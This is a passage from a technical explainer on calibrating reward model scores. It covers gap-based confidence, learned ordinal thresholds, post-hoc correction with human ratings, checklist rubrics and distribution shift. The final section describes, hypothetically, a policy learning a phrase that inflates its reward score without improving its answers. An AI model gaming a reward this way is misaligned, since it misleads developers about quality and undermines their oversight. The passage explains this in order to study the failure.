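confidence = σ(a · gap + b)

The values of a and b were chosen using half of a benchmark, and the result was tested on the other half. The confidence differed from the actual accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average, compared with 8.8 for ArmoRM. This is useful for training. Keeping only pairs with a gap above 0.2 left about half the data, and the model was right on 87% of those pairs.

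But a prompt shift leaves the gap, and therefore the confidence, unchanged. If a model is 90% confident about 100 pairs and picks the better answer in 90 of them, it is well calibrated even if all 200 answers are terrible. Calibrated grades, by contrast, have to match how often answers are acceptable, so about 70% of the answers given a 70% chance of being acceptable should be acceptable.

Asking people how much better the winner is doesn't remove this difference. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on pairs with labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". They learned thresholds that divide the possible score gaps into ranges, one for each label, whereas earlier methods used a hand-chosen weight or margin for each label.

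For example, suppose a gap between 0.5 and 1.5 corresponds to "slightly better", a gap between 1.5 and 3 to "better" and a larger gap to "significantly better". If the actual gap is 2, the chance that a rater chooses "better" is

σ(3 − 2) − σ(1.5 − 2) = 0.73 − 0.38 = 0.35

The chance of "significantly better" is 0.27, and the chance of "slightly better" is 0.20. The remaining 0.18 covers ties and preferences for the other answer.

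The thresholds give score gaps a unit by connecting them to words that raters use. But they don't show how good either answer is, because the formula uses only the gap between the scores, and one very bad answer can be significantly better than another. The unit is also only as consistent as the raters. If they say "significantly better" more readily about poems than about recipes, the same gap will mean different things for the two.

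On 448 test pairs, the jointly trained model's predicted labels were off by 1.06 steps on average. Afsharrad and colleagues also trained ordinary reward models and fitted thresholds to their gaps afterwards, and the best of these was off by 1.73 steps. The jointly trained model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time, and the others did so at most 16.1% of the time. Learning the thresholds during training therefore produced gaps that matched people's descriptions better than fitting the thresholds afterwards did.

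They also report that when an ordinary Bradley–Terry model chose the wrong answer on RewardBench, the average gap between the two scores was 3.83 points, compared with 0.50 for the model with learned thresholds. Part of this drop may come from a smaller scoring scale rather than milder errors, because the new method penalises large thresholds, which could shrink all its gaps.

### Correcting scores with a few human ratings

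Post-hoc calibration converts an existing reward model's scores into grades. A developer collects human ratings for some answers and fits a curve from scores to ratings. If answers that score 4 have an average rating of 6 out of 10, the curve maps 4 to 6. The ratings supply a fixed point and a unit, and the reward model needs no further training.

As with Landesberg's calibration of model judges, converting scores to grades with a single rising curve keeps all the answers in the same order, so it can't correct a reward model that scores answers to some prompts too high relative to answers to others. If the model scores tax answers above better answers about rice, no such curve can put the rice answers first.

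The developer could fit a separate correction for each topic, but this takes many more ratings. If the difference between a person's rating and the model's score has a standard deviation of 1 point within a topic, 25 ratings give that topic's average correction with a standard error of 0.2 points. Ten topics would need 250 ratings, and prompts within a topic may still need different corrections. The formulas that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted to half of their prompts didn't clearly beat raw scores on the other half.

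Human ratings are more effective for correcting a system's average. Suppose a reward model gives a system's 5,000 answers an average of 7.2, and people rate 200 of those answers, chosen at random. On the 200, the model's average is 7.1 and the people's average is 6.4, so the model's scores seem to be 0.7 points too high, and the corrected average is 6.5. If the differences between the model's and people's scores for each answer have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the correction is 0.14. The correction works even if the prompt levels are badly wrong, because a random sample includes those errors in the right proportions, but it doesn't make the grade of any single answer accurate.

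### Checklists instead of one overall judgement

A rubric replaces the question "How good is this?" with criteria that a judge can check separately. For a request to describe a chart, the criteria might be whether the answer names the highest bar, gives its value and mentions the year. Meeting a criterion means the same thing whatever other answers the judge has seen, so a rubric can supply fixed points without human ratings of every answer.

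In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) had language models write a checklist for each combination of a picture and an instruction, with each criterion weighted 1, 2 or 3. A judge checks every answer three times, giving it 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The final score is the weighted sum of the median scores for each criterion.

These checklists raised a 30-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on five sets of preference pairs from 71.7% to 74.8%. Asking it to reason step by step without a checklist lowered its accuracy to 69.2%. On one of the five sets, however, the checklists lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 69.1%.

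Yu and colleagues also used the checklists to choose training pairs for DPO. The chosen answer had to meet nearly all the essential criteria in full, and the rejected one had to have a definite fault. Ordinary preference pairs don't guarantee either. The original policy averaged 81.1 on three visual question benchmarks. Training on pairs selected with checklists raised this to 82.7, while training on pairs selected only by whether the final answer was correct lowered it to 75.8. Both selection methods could use a fixed standard, so the checklists' advantage probably comes from their extra detail.

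The weighted sums are on different scales, so they can't be compared as grades. A perfect answer scores 8 on a checklist with weights of 3, 3 and 2, but only 4 on one with weights of 3 and 1. An answer that earns half the points on the first checklist gets the same score as a perfect answer on the second. Dividing each sum by the checklist's maximum would fix this, but one checklist might still be much easier to satisfy than another.

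Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, built a scorer for generated and edited pictures. It writes its own checklist, answers yes or no to each item, summarises the results and gives a final score. They first trained it on about 48,000 examples with expert-checked scores, then used preference pairs to help it separate pictures of similar quality.

Training on the pairs with a Bradley–Terry-style reward drove the scores to the ends of the scale, because widening the gap always increased the reward, even when the order was already correct. Bai and colleagues therefore stopped rewarding any gap beyond a set margin. If the margin is 1 point and the rejected picture's average score is 5, scoring the preferred picture 7 earns the full reward and scoring it 9 earns nothing extra. This keeps training from pushing scores to the ends of the scale. The earlier training on graded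 examples determines how high or low the scores are, since scores of 3 and 1 would satisfy the margin as well as 7 and 5.

The scorer writes its checklist after seeing the picture, so it can check for a deformed hand when there is one. But it may then judge two pictures for the same prompt by different criteria, which makes their scores harder to compare.

Rubrics also work less well when their criteria require judgement. Teacher magazine's *Using comparative judgement* describes an Australian primary school whose teachers wrote a shared rubric for writing but still couldn't use it to place pupils' work reliably. A criterion such as "uses sensory language" leaves each teacher to decide how much is enough. Examples of stronger and weaker writing can make the standard clearer, so a rubric like this still needs anchors.

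### New prompts and trained policies

Errors in anchors, ratings and checklists carry over into the grades. If a checklist omits an important safety warning, an answer without that warning can still get full marks, even when the judge applies the checklist carefully.

A correction may also fail on new material. If a developer calibrates a scorer on everyday questions and then uses it for legal advice, the old ratings provide no evidence about the new prompt levels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a practical guide to fast decision models, lists calibration under changing data among the field's open challenges.

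Training a policy on the score changes the data in a particularly harmful way. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 16 answers, half of the gain in score was luck. A calibration curve that halves every score's distance from the average would correct for this, so calibration can still work with best-of-n as long as the answers come from the same policy.

Suppose that during training the policy learns to use a phrase that adds 2 points to an answer's score without improving the answer. The old curve then overstates the quality of every answer with the phrase by 1 point. To correct this, the developer would need to have people rate the new policy's answers and then refit the curve. If training continues on the corrected score, the policy can still gain from the phrase, because a rising curve gives an answer a higher score with the phrase than without it.
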